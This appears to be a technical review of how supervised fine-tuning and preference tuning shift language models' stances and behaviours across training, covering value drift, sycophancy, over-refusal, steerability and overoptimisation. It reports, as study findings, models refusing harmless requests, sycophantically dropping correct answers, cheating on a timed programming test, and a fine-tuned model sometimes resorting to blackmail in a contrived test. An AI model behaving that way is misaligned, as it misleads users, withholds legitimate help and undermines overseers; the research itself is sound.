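A drift magnitude of 0.38 for the neutral stance means that roughly 38 more answers in every hundred are neutral. Drift time measures how early the change comes, as the share of the stage's steps that pass before the probability enters the 95% confidence interval of its eventual peak or low point.

The labels seem reliable. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with GPT-4o on 93% of 25,000 answers, and a manual check of 100 answers found no systematic problem. But the three stance categories are coarse. "Neutral" covers both answers that weigh each side and answers that only disclaim an opinion, and two supportive answers count as the same even if their reasons conflict. With only 50 questions per topic, sampling error could shift a single probability by as much as 0.14. Estimates of change between checkpoints are more precise because every checkpoint uses the same questions.

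### How quickly SFT moves stances

Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned four pretrained models (Llama-3 3B and 8B, and Qwen3 4B and 8B) for three epochs, each on one of two SFT datasets. The WildChat data was about 256,000 examples from real conversations with a chatbot. The Alpaca data was about 47,000 instructions and answers that an older OpenAI model had generated from 175 human-written examples.

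Training on WildChat raised Llama-3-3B's probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. Training on Alpaca raised it by only 0.01, but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. These shifts match the stances in the data, where 72.3% of the sampled WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive. Both datasets were meant to teach models to follow instructions, but training on them also changed the model's stance on immigration.

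The drift time of 0.09 is a small fraction of the WildChat run, but it covers more than 65,000 examples, because the run had about 6,000 steps of 128 examples each. That is slightly more than a full pass over UltraFeedback. The team saved its first checkpoint at step 500, close to the measured drift time, so the change may have come earlier.

Some of this change may be a habit of phrasing. WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5, which often declined to take sides. When asked about teaching children about gender identities after SFT on WildChat, Llama-3-8B said it had no personal opinions, then argued that such teaching promotes inclusivity. A model can quickly learn to add the disclaimer without changing much of what it argues.

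### Small shifts on standard preference data

The team then trained the SFT models for three epochs on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF, using PPO, DPO or SimPO. SimPO is a relative of DPO that drops the reference model. It compares the average log-probability per token of the two responses and asks for a fixed margin $\gamma$ between them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) - \gamma\Big),$$

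where $|y|$ is the length of a response in tokens. On abortion, the stances of Llama-3-3B stayed nearly flat under all three methods and on both datasets. Bhatia and colleagues describe the overall effect of preference tuning as "minimal to no value drift."

Their own figures don't fully support this. On climate change, support moved by 0.20 under PPO and 0.27 under SimPO. Both shifts are larger than the 0.15 rise in support for immigration under Alpaca, which the team presents as an effect of SFT.

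They also take low drift times as a sign that any change comes early in preference tuning. But drift time is not very informative when the drift is tiny, because the starting probability may already lie within the confidence interval of the peak, and which checkpoint counts as the arrival is then a matter of chance. In a later set of PPO runs, for example, the probability of support changed by no more than 0.05 on any topic, yet the drift times ranged from 0.23 to 1.00.

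Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small shifts to the preference data. In UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, the two responses in a pair express similar values and differ mostly in length, tone or writing style. Training on these comparisons therefore does little to change the model's stance, however well it learns them.

### Widening the value gap

To test this explanation, the team built preference pairs with a wide value gap. They took 9,453 prompts related to the 11 topics from the two standard datasets and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct answer each one once as a strong supporter of a position and once as a strong opponent. They labeled the supportive response as chosen in one version of the data and the opposing response as chosen in the other.

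The table shows the change in the probability of the chosen stance, averaged over the 11 topics and calculated from the team's results for models after SFT on WildChat.

| Method | Llama-3-3B, support chosen | Llama-3-3B, oppose chosen | Qwen3-4B, support chosen | Qwen3-4B, oppose chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| DPO | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| SimPO | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.00 |

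DPO can clearly move a model's stances when the preference data favour a particular stance. Bhatia and colleagues report that it amplifies stances the SFT model already leans towards and moves the model only partway towards others. In their main example, DPO raised Llama-3-3B's support for immigration by 0.53 when support was the chosen stance. When opposition was chosen, opposition rose by 0.46 but did not become the model's main stance.

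Qwen3-4B fits this description well, but Llama-3-3B doesn't. On average, Llama-3-3B's opposition rose slightly more than its support, perhaps because support started higher and had less room to grow. On abortion, its opposition rose by 90 percentage points, from at most 10% to at least 90%.

The team attributes the partial shifts to a stronger gradient on responses that the reference model already finds likely. However, every pair starts with the same weight in DPO. The formula for the optimum offers a simpler explanation, since the same difference in reward multiplies the odds of a response by the same factor wherever they start. Treating two stances as two possible responses, suppose training multiplies the odds of the chosen one by 20:

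| Probability before training | Odds multiplied by 4 | Odds multiplied by 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 73% | 93% |
| 2% | 8% | 29% |

A stance that starts at 40% comes to dominate, while one that starts at 2% remains in the minority, although the model has learned the same lesson about both. Multiplying the odds by 4 is nearly half of the full change in log-odds. A run that stops there raises the familiar stance from 40% to about 73%, but the unfamiliar one only from 2% to about 8%. Someone reading the outputs could easily conclude that the model had learned nothing about the unfamiliar stance.

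The timing of the DPO shifts also matters for shorter runs. With 32 pairs in each step, one pass over the synthetic data takes about 295 steps and the whole run about 886. For Llama-3-3B, the chosen stance came close to its peak only at step 400 or later in 18 of the 22 combinations of topic and chosen stance, so a customary one-epoch run would have ended before then. Stopping that early might have lost little of the shift, because drift time doesn't measure how far the stance had moved by step 295, and a run planned for one epoch would also have lowered its learning rate sooner.

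### Why PPO and SimPO moved less

The team attributes PPO's tiny shifts to its KL penalty, and found that a smaller penalty allowed larger shifts. For SimPO, they cite the fixed margin, because the training signal fades once the model reaches it. But they trained DPO with a learning rate of 0.00001, 20 times the rate they used for PPO and SimPO, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the method from that of the learning rate.

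SimPO's small effect is especially hard to explain by its objective alone. SimPO has no reference model to limit how far the model moves, yet it produced hardly any shift towards opposition. Changing the margin made little difference. When support was the chosen stance, Llama-3-3B typically came close to its peak only after 79% of the SimPO run, which suggests that the model was still learning late in training. SimPO's modest shifts may therefore be partly due to training ending too early.

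The results on climate change are similar. When Llama-3-3B was trained on synthetic pairs in which the supportive response was chosen, its support rose by 0.05 under PPO and 0.24 under SimPO. Both increases were smaller than those on standard data, which were 0.20 and 0.27, even though the wider value gap in the synthetic pairs should have produced larger shifts. But three epochs of UltraFeedback take about 5,700 steps, more than six times as many as the synthetic run, and the extra steps may have made up for the weaker contrast.

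PPO doesn't always preserve a model's stances. The team's appendix shows much larger shifts in stance when PPO started from a model trained on Alpaca, but these figures may be unreliable because the next table repeats the same magnitudes.

The contrast within the synthetic pairs is also much blunter than a fine distinction would be. Qwen was instructed to show strong support or opposition in every response. DPO's success with such pairs doesn't show that it could teach a model the difference between the two answers about the polluting factory.

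### The direction of beta's effect

Bhatia and colleagues report that a larger beta keeps the model closer to the reference model in PPO, which is the usual effect. For DPO they report the opposite, that smaller values "increase adherence" to the reference model and reduce drift, and they say their tests with different betas confirm this.

At DPO's optimum, a smaller beta lets the model move further from the reference model. A finite run can reverse this, but by Kruzhilov's estimate only when beta is below about 0.003, and Bhatia and colleagues normally used 0.1. For the reversal to happen around 0.1, learning would have to effectively stop at a gradient size about 36 times the value he found. Adaptive optimisers and different learning rates could change that figure, but the statement that a smaller beta allows less movement may simply be a mistake. It is weak grounds for lowering beta to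 protect a model's existing values.

### Evidence from Gemini and Olmo

In an informal 2026 update, *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, Google DeepMind's language-model interpretability team reported a similar pattern in commercial models. The team applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, using Gemini's own training data. It then compared the resulting models with the production versions, which also go through later stages such as reinforcement learning.

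Some of the tests put the model in a dilemma and recorded whether it made the wrong choice or recognised that it was in a test. Others measured how often it refused harmless requests, complied with harmful ones or cheated on a programming task that timed its solution. The team also looked for unwanted behaviours in responses to 50,000 anonymised user prompts. The SFT-only and production models were "remarkably similar" on all these measures. This surprised the researchers, who now see SFT as a good stage for safety interventions.

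According to the paper, the finding shouldn't be extended to other model families and may not hold for future versions of Gemini. The comparison also covers all training after SFT, so it doesn't isolate the effect of preference tuning. Two models can refuse harmful requests equally often and still differ in how they choose between two similarly acceptable answers.

SFT can pass on the results of earlier preference tuning, because the example responses often come from another model that has already been tuned. In a follow-up, Google DeepMind trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the SFT data of Olmo 3, an open model, and varied only which model had written the responses. With responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the trained model often expressed doubt that the year was 2026 and sometimes used blackmail in a contrived test. These traits largely disappeared with the original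 Olmo responses, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. A third trait, expressing distress after repeated criticism, hardly depended on which model had written the responses.

Filtering the data did not remove the traits. When the team dropped the 734 prompts whose responses mentioned a date, the model's confusion about the year barely changed. Replacing Gemini's responses to those prompts with Olmo's did remove it. If a developer trains a behaviour into one model with reinforcement learning, later models can acquire it through SFT on that model's responses. Some of the SFT-only Gemini models' safety may therefore come from preference tuning of another model. A short preference-tuning run would then leave less unlearned, because the model would already have learned much of the intended behaviour during SFT.

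In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels found that the safety-related values of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct became stronger during SFT and weaker during preference tuning with DPO. They could predict the DPO changes without training on the DPO dataset, by comparing the model's internal states on the dataset's chosen and rejected responses with directions that represented each value. The predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation of 0.741.

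Most of the change came from the model refusing fewer requests. Sun and colleagues think their method was probably detecting this single habit, not many separate values. Their result is consistent with a value gap, because the comparisons contained a broad contrast that the model could learn. RLHF can likewise change particular behaviours, such as flattery, without much effect on stances towards abortion or immigration.

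### Preferences in the first half of a response

Even when chosen and rejected responses differ, a model may learn most of what benchmarks measure from their openings alone. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) cut off the end of every response in a preference dataset and trained on the rest. They trained reward models based on Gemma 2B and tested them on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. They also used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the Skywork data and measured its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4o as the judge.

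| Share of each response kept | Reward model, Skywork | Reward model, UltraFeedback | Reward model, RLHFlow | Reward model, SHP | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75.9% | 73.9% | 66.0% | 70.1% | 24.9% |
| 50% | 75.9% | 73.3% | 72.2% | 70.6% | 25.2% |
| 40% | 76.4% | 71.9% | 69.7% | 69.9% | 24.9% |
| 33% | 70.0% | 70.2% | 62.4% | 68.8% | 23.5% |
| 25% | 69.9% | 63.6% | 55.6% | 67.1% | 21.1% |

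Training on the first half of each response worked about as well as training on the whole, and on RLHFlow it worked better. The pattern also held for SHP, which contains human-written responses, so it isn't limited to text from language models. Shorter extracts did worse. DPO on the full responses raised the win rate by only 3.4 points, from 21.5%. Training on a third of each response lost about 40% of that gain, and training on a quarter lost all of it, though Qi and colleagues call the losses small.

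The totals also hide losses in some categories. When Qi and colleagues halved the Skywork responses, the reward model's overall score stayed the same, but its accuracy fell from 80.7% to 73.2% on ordinary chat and rose from 70.4% to 77.7% on reasoning.

Length may explain part of the result. The team kept a fixed percentage of each response, so a chosen response that was twice as long as the rejected one was still twice as long afterwards. The cut would not hurt a reward model that relies on length.

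Qi and colleagues also compared a DPO-trained model with its SFT version token by token. The KL divergence between the two was highest at the start of a response and fell over later tokens. We should partly expect this, because the models write one token at a time, and both tend to continue in the same vein once an answer has opened with a refusal or a disclaimer. A model can therefore change the stance it expresses in a whole answer by learning a few different first words.

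These experiments shortened the responses rather than the training, so they are evidence about what a model could learn from the data in a longer run. They suggest that little after the opening of a response would improve benchmark scores. But a difference in values may appear later in a response. The two answers about the factory could share their first three paragraphs and differ only in the recommendation, and cutting each in half would leave two identical texts with opposite labels. Qi and colleagues warn that training on shortened responses may improve scores while taking a model further from human values. They also acknowledge that DPO may be poor at learning from later tokens, in which case even training on full responses would not teach such a difference.

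### What a longer run could add

A small value gap can have more than one cause, and the cause affects whether further training would help. Suppose 5% of the pairs in a dataset contrast two stances, and the supportive response is always chosen. Support is then 5 percentage points more common among chosen responses than among rejected ones. The gap would be the same if half the pairs contrasted two stances and the supportive response were chosen in 55% of them.

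When contrasts in stance are rare but consistent, the model may learn them late, as Im and Li found for concepts with few examples, so longer training could help. When they are common but conflicting, most of the labels cancel out. Once the model has reached the small margin that a 55/45 split supports, further training can only make it memorise individual labels. If the two responses never differ in stance, the comparisons can't teach the model which stance to prefer.

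After three epochs of preference tuning on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF, most stances were still close to where SFT had put them, so stopping after one epoch probably makes little difference to a model's values. A developer who wants to change those values would do better to add preference pairs whose responses express contrasting values than to train longer on pairs without that contrast. The length of the run matters more with contrasting pairs, because most of Llama-3-3B's stances had not yet settled after one epoch of DPO on them.

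## How behaviour changes as RLHF goes on

Preference tuning on standard data hardly changes a model's stances on topics such as immigration, but it does change other behaviour, some within a few dozen steps and some only much later. The early evidence comes from Anthropic's tests of checkpoints from its own RLHF runs in 2022 and 2023, and those models are now outdated. Newer studies cover more recent models, but most compare models only at the end of each training stage, so they provide little evidence about the steps in between.

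### Refusal came before helpfulness

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained models of up to 52 billion parameters on crowdworkers' comparisons of two responses. The workers picked the better response for helpfulness. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful response, which counted as the rejected one in training.

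The team periodically used the reward model to score the 52-billion-parameter model's responses to new helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. The harmlessness score rose into the top tail of the range seen in the comparison data, while the helpfulness score stayed well inside that range. They concluded that the model was over-optimised for harmlessness and probably still under-optimised for helpfulness. Many models from this phase gave the same exaggerated answer to anything remotely sensitive, such as advising therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure.

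Bai and colleagues think refusal is easier to learn. "I can't answer that" scores well on almost any provocative prompt, so the model only has to recognise harmful requests. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

The models did not learn the subtler response the team had hoped for, "hostage negotiation", in which the model explains why a request is harmful and perhaps talks the user out of it. Crowdworkers had picked the worse response at each turn, so the comparisons showed what to avoid but gave almost no guidance on what an excellent answer looks like. Training for more steps on the same data would not have supplied that guidance.

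For much of training, the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Bai and colleagues explain this with a series expansion. A small change $\delta$ in the model's output probabilities changes the expected reward in proportion to $\delta$, but it changes the KL divergence in proportion to $\delta^2$, so

$$\text{gain in reward} \propto \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

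If the gain in reward grows with the square root of the KL divergence throughout a run, a checkpoint at a quarter of the final KL divergence has half the final gain. The team conjectured that in the range where this relation holds, training mostly makes the model favour behaviours it already has and teaches few new skills. But an average reward can't show which behaviours make up the second half of the gain.

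Another of their results suggests that learning fine distinctions between good answers requires new data more than extra training steps. The team collected fresh comparisons about once a week, using the latest RLHF models to write the responses. Their final reward model ranked 74% of pairs correctly when the responses came from the earliest models, but only 67% when they came from the RLHF models, whose responses were better and harder to tell apart. They then trained one model on the early comparisons and another on an equally large mixture of early and later ones. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second model.

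### Bias by number of steps

In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2023), Ganguli, Askell and colleagues trained models of 810 million to 175 billion parameters to be helpful. They tested each model after 50 training steps and then at every hundredth step up to 1,000. They posed each question in three ways: alone, with an instruction to avoid bias, and with that instruction plus a chance to reason before answering.

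BBQ is a test made up of questions that invite a stereotype. In one example, a grandfather and grandson are trying to book a cab, and the model must say which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. Nothing in the text settles it, so the right answer is that it can't be determined. The bias score is 0 for an unbiased model and 1 for a model whose answers all fit a negative stereotype. After 800 steps, the larger models scored about 0.20 without an instruction. In the largest model, the instruction cut the score by about 43%, and adding reasoning cut it by 84%. More RLHF steps lowered the score under all three prompts, most of all with the plain instruction. The effect was strongest at 1,000 steps, the last checkpoint, so the model may still have been improving.

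In a second test, the model fills in a pronoun in sentences such as one about a nurse whose shift is ending. Ganguli and colleagues measured the correlation between the model's probability of choosing a female pronoun and the real share of women in each occupation. At 50 steps, the 175-billion-parameter model's correlation was already close to 0 when it was told to avoid stereotypes and given a chance to reason, and close to 1 when it was told to match the employment figures. Further training had no clear effect. The team speculates that this task is easier than the others.

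In the third test, a model must say whether a law professor should admit a student to a class, and only the student's race varies. The table gives the 175-billion-parameter model's probability of admitting a Black student minus its probability of admitting an otherwise identical white student.

| Prompt | After 50 steps | Equal treatment | Later in the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | about −15 points | never reached | −3 points at 800 steps |
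| Instruction to be fair | −15 points | about 600 steps | +10 points at 1,000 steps |
| Instruction and reasoning | −5 points | about 200 steps | +7 points at 800 steps |

With the instruction, the model would pass this test at step 600 and fail it at step 1,000. At step 600 its average preference was crossing zero on the way from one direction to the other, so a pass wouldn't mean it had learned to ignore race. Ganguli and colleagues take no position on which outcome is right, because some contexts may call for correcting past injustice. They also point out that the test would miss subtler discrimination, such as giving exam scores more weight than grades when that favours one group.

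Some of the improvement with training probably comes from better instruction-following, as the team suggests, rather than a finer understanding of fairness. This can't explain all of it, because bias also fell when the prompt contained no instruction. In the admissions test, the number of RLHF steps made the most difference in models above 22 billion parameters. The team saw this as the size at which models become able to correct such biases on request. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) disputes that threshold.

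### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that two forms of it increased during the reinforcement-learning stage of Anthropic's Claude 2. Claude's feedback on an argument depended more on whether the user liked the argument, and Claude more often repeated a user's mistake, for example by attributing a poem to the wrong poet after the user had done so. Both forms were present before this stage, so earlier training had contributed too.

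The preference data slightly favoured sycophancy. In 15,000 helpfulness comparisons from HH-RLHF, matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which response people preferred, although no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points. The reward model for Claude 2 favoured sycophancy more strongly, scoring a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction for 95% of misconceptions. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still won 45% of the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes how a reward model can turn many small advantages for agreeable answers into a general rule that agreement is good, and how optimisation then strengthens the model's habit of agreeing.

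More optimisation does not always have this effect. When Sharma and colleagues used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses from another model, the chosen responses mimicked users' mistakes less often. The result seems to depend on the starting model, the prompts and the optimisation method.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models at the end of each training stage. The table gives the models' sycophancy scores after SFT and after preference tuning.

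| Behaviour | SmolLM3 3B | Olmo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a correct answer under pushback | 53.4% → 48.0% | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
| Siding with the user's stated opinion | 91.8% → 91.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
| Protecting the user's self-image when giving advice | 76.6% → 74.2% | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

Preference tuning raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average, and Yang and colleagues conclude that it is not the main source of sycophancy. They acknowledge that SFT may have passed on sycophancy from other models' preference tuning. Three of the four increases were in Olmo 3, which suggests a cause specific to its preference data.

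Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, asked Olmo 3 7B 1,000 factual questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged each answer with 11 kinds of pushback. The model dropped its correct answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% of the time after DPO. Yang and colleagues' smaller increase may reflect a harsher test, in which the pushback escalated to arguments and citations. The SFT model already gave way about 60% of the time in that test.

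In nearly half of Olmo 3's preference pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. The larger Qwen model gives way to pushback 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. DPO on these pairs alone produced a model that gave way at a rate of 35%, compared with 0.6% when the chosen and rejected labels were swapped. The pairs contain no examples of the behaviour. Only 11 conversations in the whole dataset include a factual correction by the user, and in those the user was right to ask for a change. Removing up to 60,000 suspect pairs made little difference.

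The signal is too subtle for a reader to see in a single pair, but the model learned it in one epoch, the length of the DPO stage according to the model's technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025). Im and Li's analysis of the first DPO step suggests this happened because a contrast that is faint in each pair can still dominate the update if it points the same way in most of them. Tülu 3's pairs came from a wider mix of models, and its rate fell slightly during DPO. When Blank and colleagues rewrote those pairs with the two Qwen models, the rate more than doubled.

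Two checkpoints can also give way to user objections at the same average rate but in different scenarios. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 checkpoints from 30 open training paths, starting early in pretraining. They gave each model a short moral scenario, wrote its first verdict, and then had the user object. The average rate of giving way usually changed only modestly between the pretrained and released models, by a median of 0.11 in either direction. Which scenarios a model gave way on was mostly settled later. For Olmo 3 7B Instruct, the SFT checkpoint predicted the released model's pattern with a score of 0.53 and the DPO checkpoint with a score of 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match.

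Researchers disagree about how much sycophancy exists before SFT. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 checkpoints in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* and found that pretrained models already follow a claim placed in the prompt, but mostly keep their answer when a user merely objects. Every later checkpoint dropped its answer more often. Huang and Cai found that most of their pretrained models gave way, perhaps because they supplied the first answer, while Yao and colleagues let the model choose its own. Yao and colleagues also warn that the rate of changed answers depends on both how strongly a suggestion moves the model and how firmly the model held its answer, so the rate can stay flat if both grow during training.

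### Losing the other point of view

A model that favours one set of values by default might still be able to argue from another when a user asks. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether training weakens this ability. They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, one at each end of a cultural dimension such as individualism and collectivism. They trained models to prefer one end, then measured three things on new questions:

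- **Default:** how often the model chooses the trained side when nobody specifies a perspective.
- **Steerability:** how often it follows instructions to answer from either side.
- **Recognition:** how often it can identify which answer expresses each side.

In the DPO experiments, GPT-4.1 mini was trained on 438 pairs per epoch for three epochs, with a checkpoint saved after each. There were 48 runs, covering both ends of six dimensions at four values of beta. At every beta, the model's default behaviour shifted almost completely to the trained side. Steerability and recognition depended much more on beta, staying above 80% at a beta of 2 and falling below 25% at 0.05. A high beta, which keeps the model close to the reference model, therefore preserved most of its ability to take the other side while still letting it learn the intended preference.

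The RLHF experiments used Llama-3.1 and varied how much the simulated annotators agreed. Six dimensions, two directions and three levels of agreement made 36 combinations, and the team trained each at eight values of beta from 0.2 to 0.001. When the annotators were unanimous, steerability and recognition fell over training at every beta, and fell faster at smaller betas.

| Agreement among annotators | Trained side chosen by default, beta 0.2 | Beta 0.001 |
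|---|---|---|
| 100 to 0 | 52% | 92% |
| 75 to 25 | 58% | 93% |
| 55 to 45 | 47% | 70% |

At the smallest beta, a three-to-one majority had the same effect as unanimity. Even the narrow majority shifted the default, although the reward models trained on it typically scored the two answers within 0.01 of each other. By the formula for the optimum, a reward difference of 0.01 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer by only 1.1 at a beta of 0.1, but by about 22,000 at 0.001. The actual shift was smaller because these reward models were close to chance at picking the answer the majority preferred.

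The results were less clear-cut when the models wrote answers in their own words. A judge rated how well each answer followed the requested side, from 1 to 7. The average was 6.28 before training and still about 6 after 48 updates at every beta, but it fell to between 4.3 and 5.5 by the end of the runs, which lasted at least 1,314 updates. The drop depended more on the length of training than on beta, and some of the runs with the strongest tie to the reference model ended up the least steerable. These figures are uncertain because about a third of the answers were malformed at several settings, and the team trained only one run per configuration.

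These experiments also used a far more one-sided training signal than standard preference data provides, because all or most of the questions favoured the same end of the same dimension. Ordinary preference tuning may therefore cause a much smaller loss.

### Whether the slow behaviours are the subtle ones

*Olmo 3* reports that with DPO, performance rises to an optimum that depends on the task, and further tuning then hurts it. A single stopping point will therefore be too early for some tasks and too late for others. The behaviours in these studies fall into four rough groups.

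| Course during training | Behaviour | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Early, then level | Choosing pronouns as instructed | Ganguli and colleagues |
| Early, then level | Refusing harmful requests | Bai and colleagues |
| Slow, perhaps still improving at the end | Being helpful | Bai and colleagues |
| Slow, perhaps still improving at the end | Avoiding stereotypes in ambiguous questions | Ganguli and colleagues |
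| Better, then worse | Treating applicants equally when told to | Ganguli and colleagues |
| Better, then worse | Performance on various tasks under DPO | *Olmo 3* |
| Growing in an unwanted direction | Sycophantic feedback and repeating users' mistakes | Sharma and colleagues |
| Growing in an unwanted direction | Failing to take the other side on request | Dierking and colleagues |

The behaviours that change slowly are not especially subtle. Helpfulness improves slowly because it covers many different tasks, and a stereotype about grandfathers and phones is easy to spot. Olmo 3's habit of dropping correct answers came from a contrast that was invisible in any single preference pair, yet the habit more than doubled in one epoch. The most delicate behaviour that Bai and colleagues hoped for was missing because of how they collected the comparisons.

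The clearest example of a fine distinction that needs longer training comes from a different method, contrastive training, which acts on the model's internal representations. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) used it before the usual safety training to teach Qwen2.5-1.5B to separate toxic prompts from harmless ones that merely sound toxic, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. After one or two epochs, the model still confused the two and refused too many harmless prompts. Three epochs gave the best results on all five tests of excessive refusal, and five epochs damaged the model's general ability.

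### What an early stop spares

Stopping RLHF early limits the changes that build up late in training. With less RLHF, Claude 2 would have given less sycophantic feedback and repeated users' mistakes less often. In the admissions test, stopping early would have kept the model from overshooting equal treatment, although the right step to stop at was 200 with one prompt and 600 with another.

The ability to take another point of view may benefit most from stopping early. The best evidence on timing comes from Dierking and colleagues' SFT runs on Llama-3.1, where the judge rated open-ended answers at several checkpoints. By update 48, the model's default position had moved 73% as far towards the trained side as it had by update 1,314, but the model's ability to take the opposite side when instructed had suffered only 24% of its eventual loss. If preference tuning follows the same course, a short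 run would teach most of the intended preference while causing only a small part of that loss.

Early stopping is less useful against side effects that the model learns at the same time as the intended behaviour. Blank and colleagues report that the scaling curves for sycophantic agreement resemble those for preference learning, so a shorter run on Olmo 3's pairs would probably reduce both. Exaggerated refusals are a similar case. Refusal was easy to learn, but helpfulness was still improving, so a shorter run could have left the model even less helpful.

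Developers can also repair some of the damage done late in training. Dierking and colleagues took Llama-3.1 models whose steerability had fallen to 0.9% during SFT and trained them briefly to recognise which answer expressed which side. Steerability rose to 95%, and the models still chose the trained side by default on 90% of questions.

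## Where runs are stopped and what longer training costs

Longer training might teach a model what an early stop leaves out, but developers seldom do it, mainly because of overoptimisation: past some point, the training score keeps improving while the responses get worse. Compute is a lesser reason. In *Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a DPO run on a 7-billion-parameter model took less than five hours on four GPUs, and PPO and its reward model took about three times as long.

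### Reward models and the peak in quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in 2022 with their "gold" reward model standing in for human judgment. They used PPO to tune a language model against smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The smaller reward model's score kept rising during training, while the gold score rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

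$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted for each reward model ($b$ is unrelated to beta). Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d^* = e^{a/b-1}$. The formula then gives the same relative gains for any $a$ and $b$:

| Distance $d$, relative to the peak | KL divergence, relative to the peak | Share of the peak gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 60% |
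| 0.5 | 0.25 | 85% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 4 | 61% |
| 2.7 | 7.4 | 0% |

Without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps. Stopping halfway to the peak therefore yields about 85% of the possible gain, while training for twice as long as it takes to reach the peak yields only 61%. A developer who is unsure where the peak lies has good reason to stop early. The formula is unreliable very close to the start of training, so the first row is the least certain. It also describes an average, so the missing 15% could be a slight loss on every prompt or a complete failure to learn one kind of distinction.

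The size of the reward model affected where the peak fell more than the size of the language model did. With larger reward models, $a$ stayed the same and $b$ shrank, which makes the peak later and higher. A language model with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the experiments did not yield an explicit law for the effect of dataset size.

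Random error in the reward model can't by itself explain the fall in the gold score. If the reward model's score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, half of every gain in it would be real, so the gold score would rise more slowly than expected but never decline. A decline requires errors that optimisation can exploit, such as high scores for kinds of response that were missing from the comparisons.

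### The same curve without a reward model

DPO can overoptimise within a single epoch, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The models learned to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared their summaries with those in the dataset. Across seven values of beta, the win rate first rose with KL divergence and then fell.

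The runs least constrained to stay close to the reference model did best a quarter of the way through the customary single epoch. The smallest model overoptimised almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO, which sets a fixed target for each preference pair. Gao, Schulman and Hilton's formula also fitted these results when win rate replaced the gold score, though a parabola in $d$ fitted about as well.

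In DPO and SLiC training, neither the loss nor the share of pairs with a positive reward margin had much relation to the win rate. IPO showed a weak relation, but only because larger models had both better training statistics and higher win rates.

### The squeezing effect on four tokens

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) describes one way that long DPO runs can do damage when the data is off-policy, meaning that people or other models wrote the preference pairs. The model being trained may assign low probability to both responses in such a pair, and much of the training then goes into making an unlikely response even less likely.

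Suppose that only four tokens could come next, with probabilities of 70% for A, 20% for B, 9% for C and 1% for D. The rejected response continues with D, so training pushes D down. If the last layer does all the learning, a step of size $s$ changes the logits $z$ as follows, where $p$ is a token's current probability:

$$z_D \leftarrow z_D - s\,(1-p_D), \qquad z_i \leftarrow z_i + s\,p_i \quad \text{for } i = \text{A, B, C}.$$

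With $s = 1$, D's logit falls by 0.99. The other three logits rise in proportion to their probabilities, A's by 0.70, B's by 0.20 and C's by 0.09. Exponentiating multiplies A's weight by 2.01, B's by 1.22 and C's by 1.09. The total weight grows by a factor of 1.76, so after the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one, only A's probability has increased.

| Steps | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
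| 0 | 70.0% | 20.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
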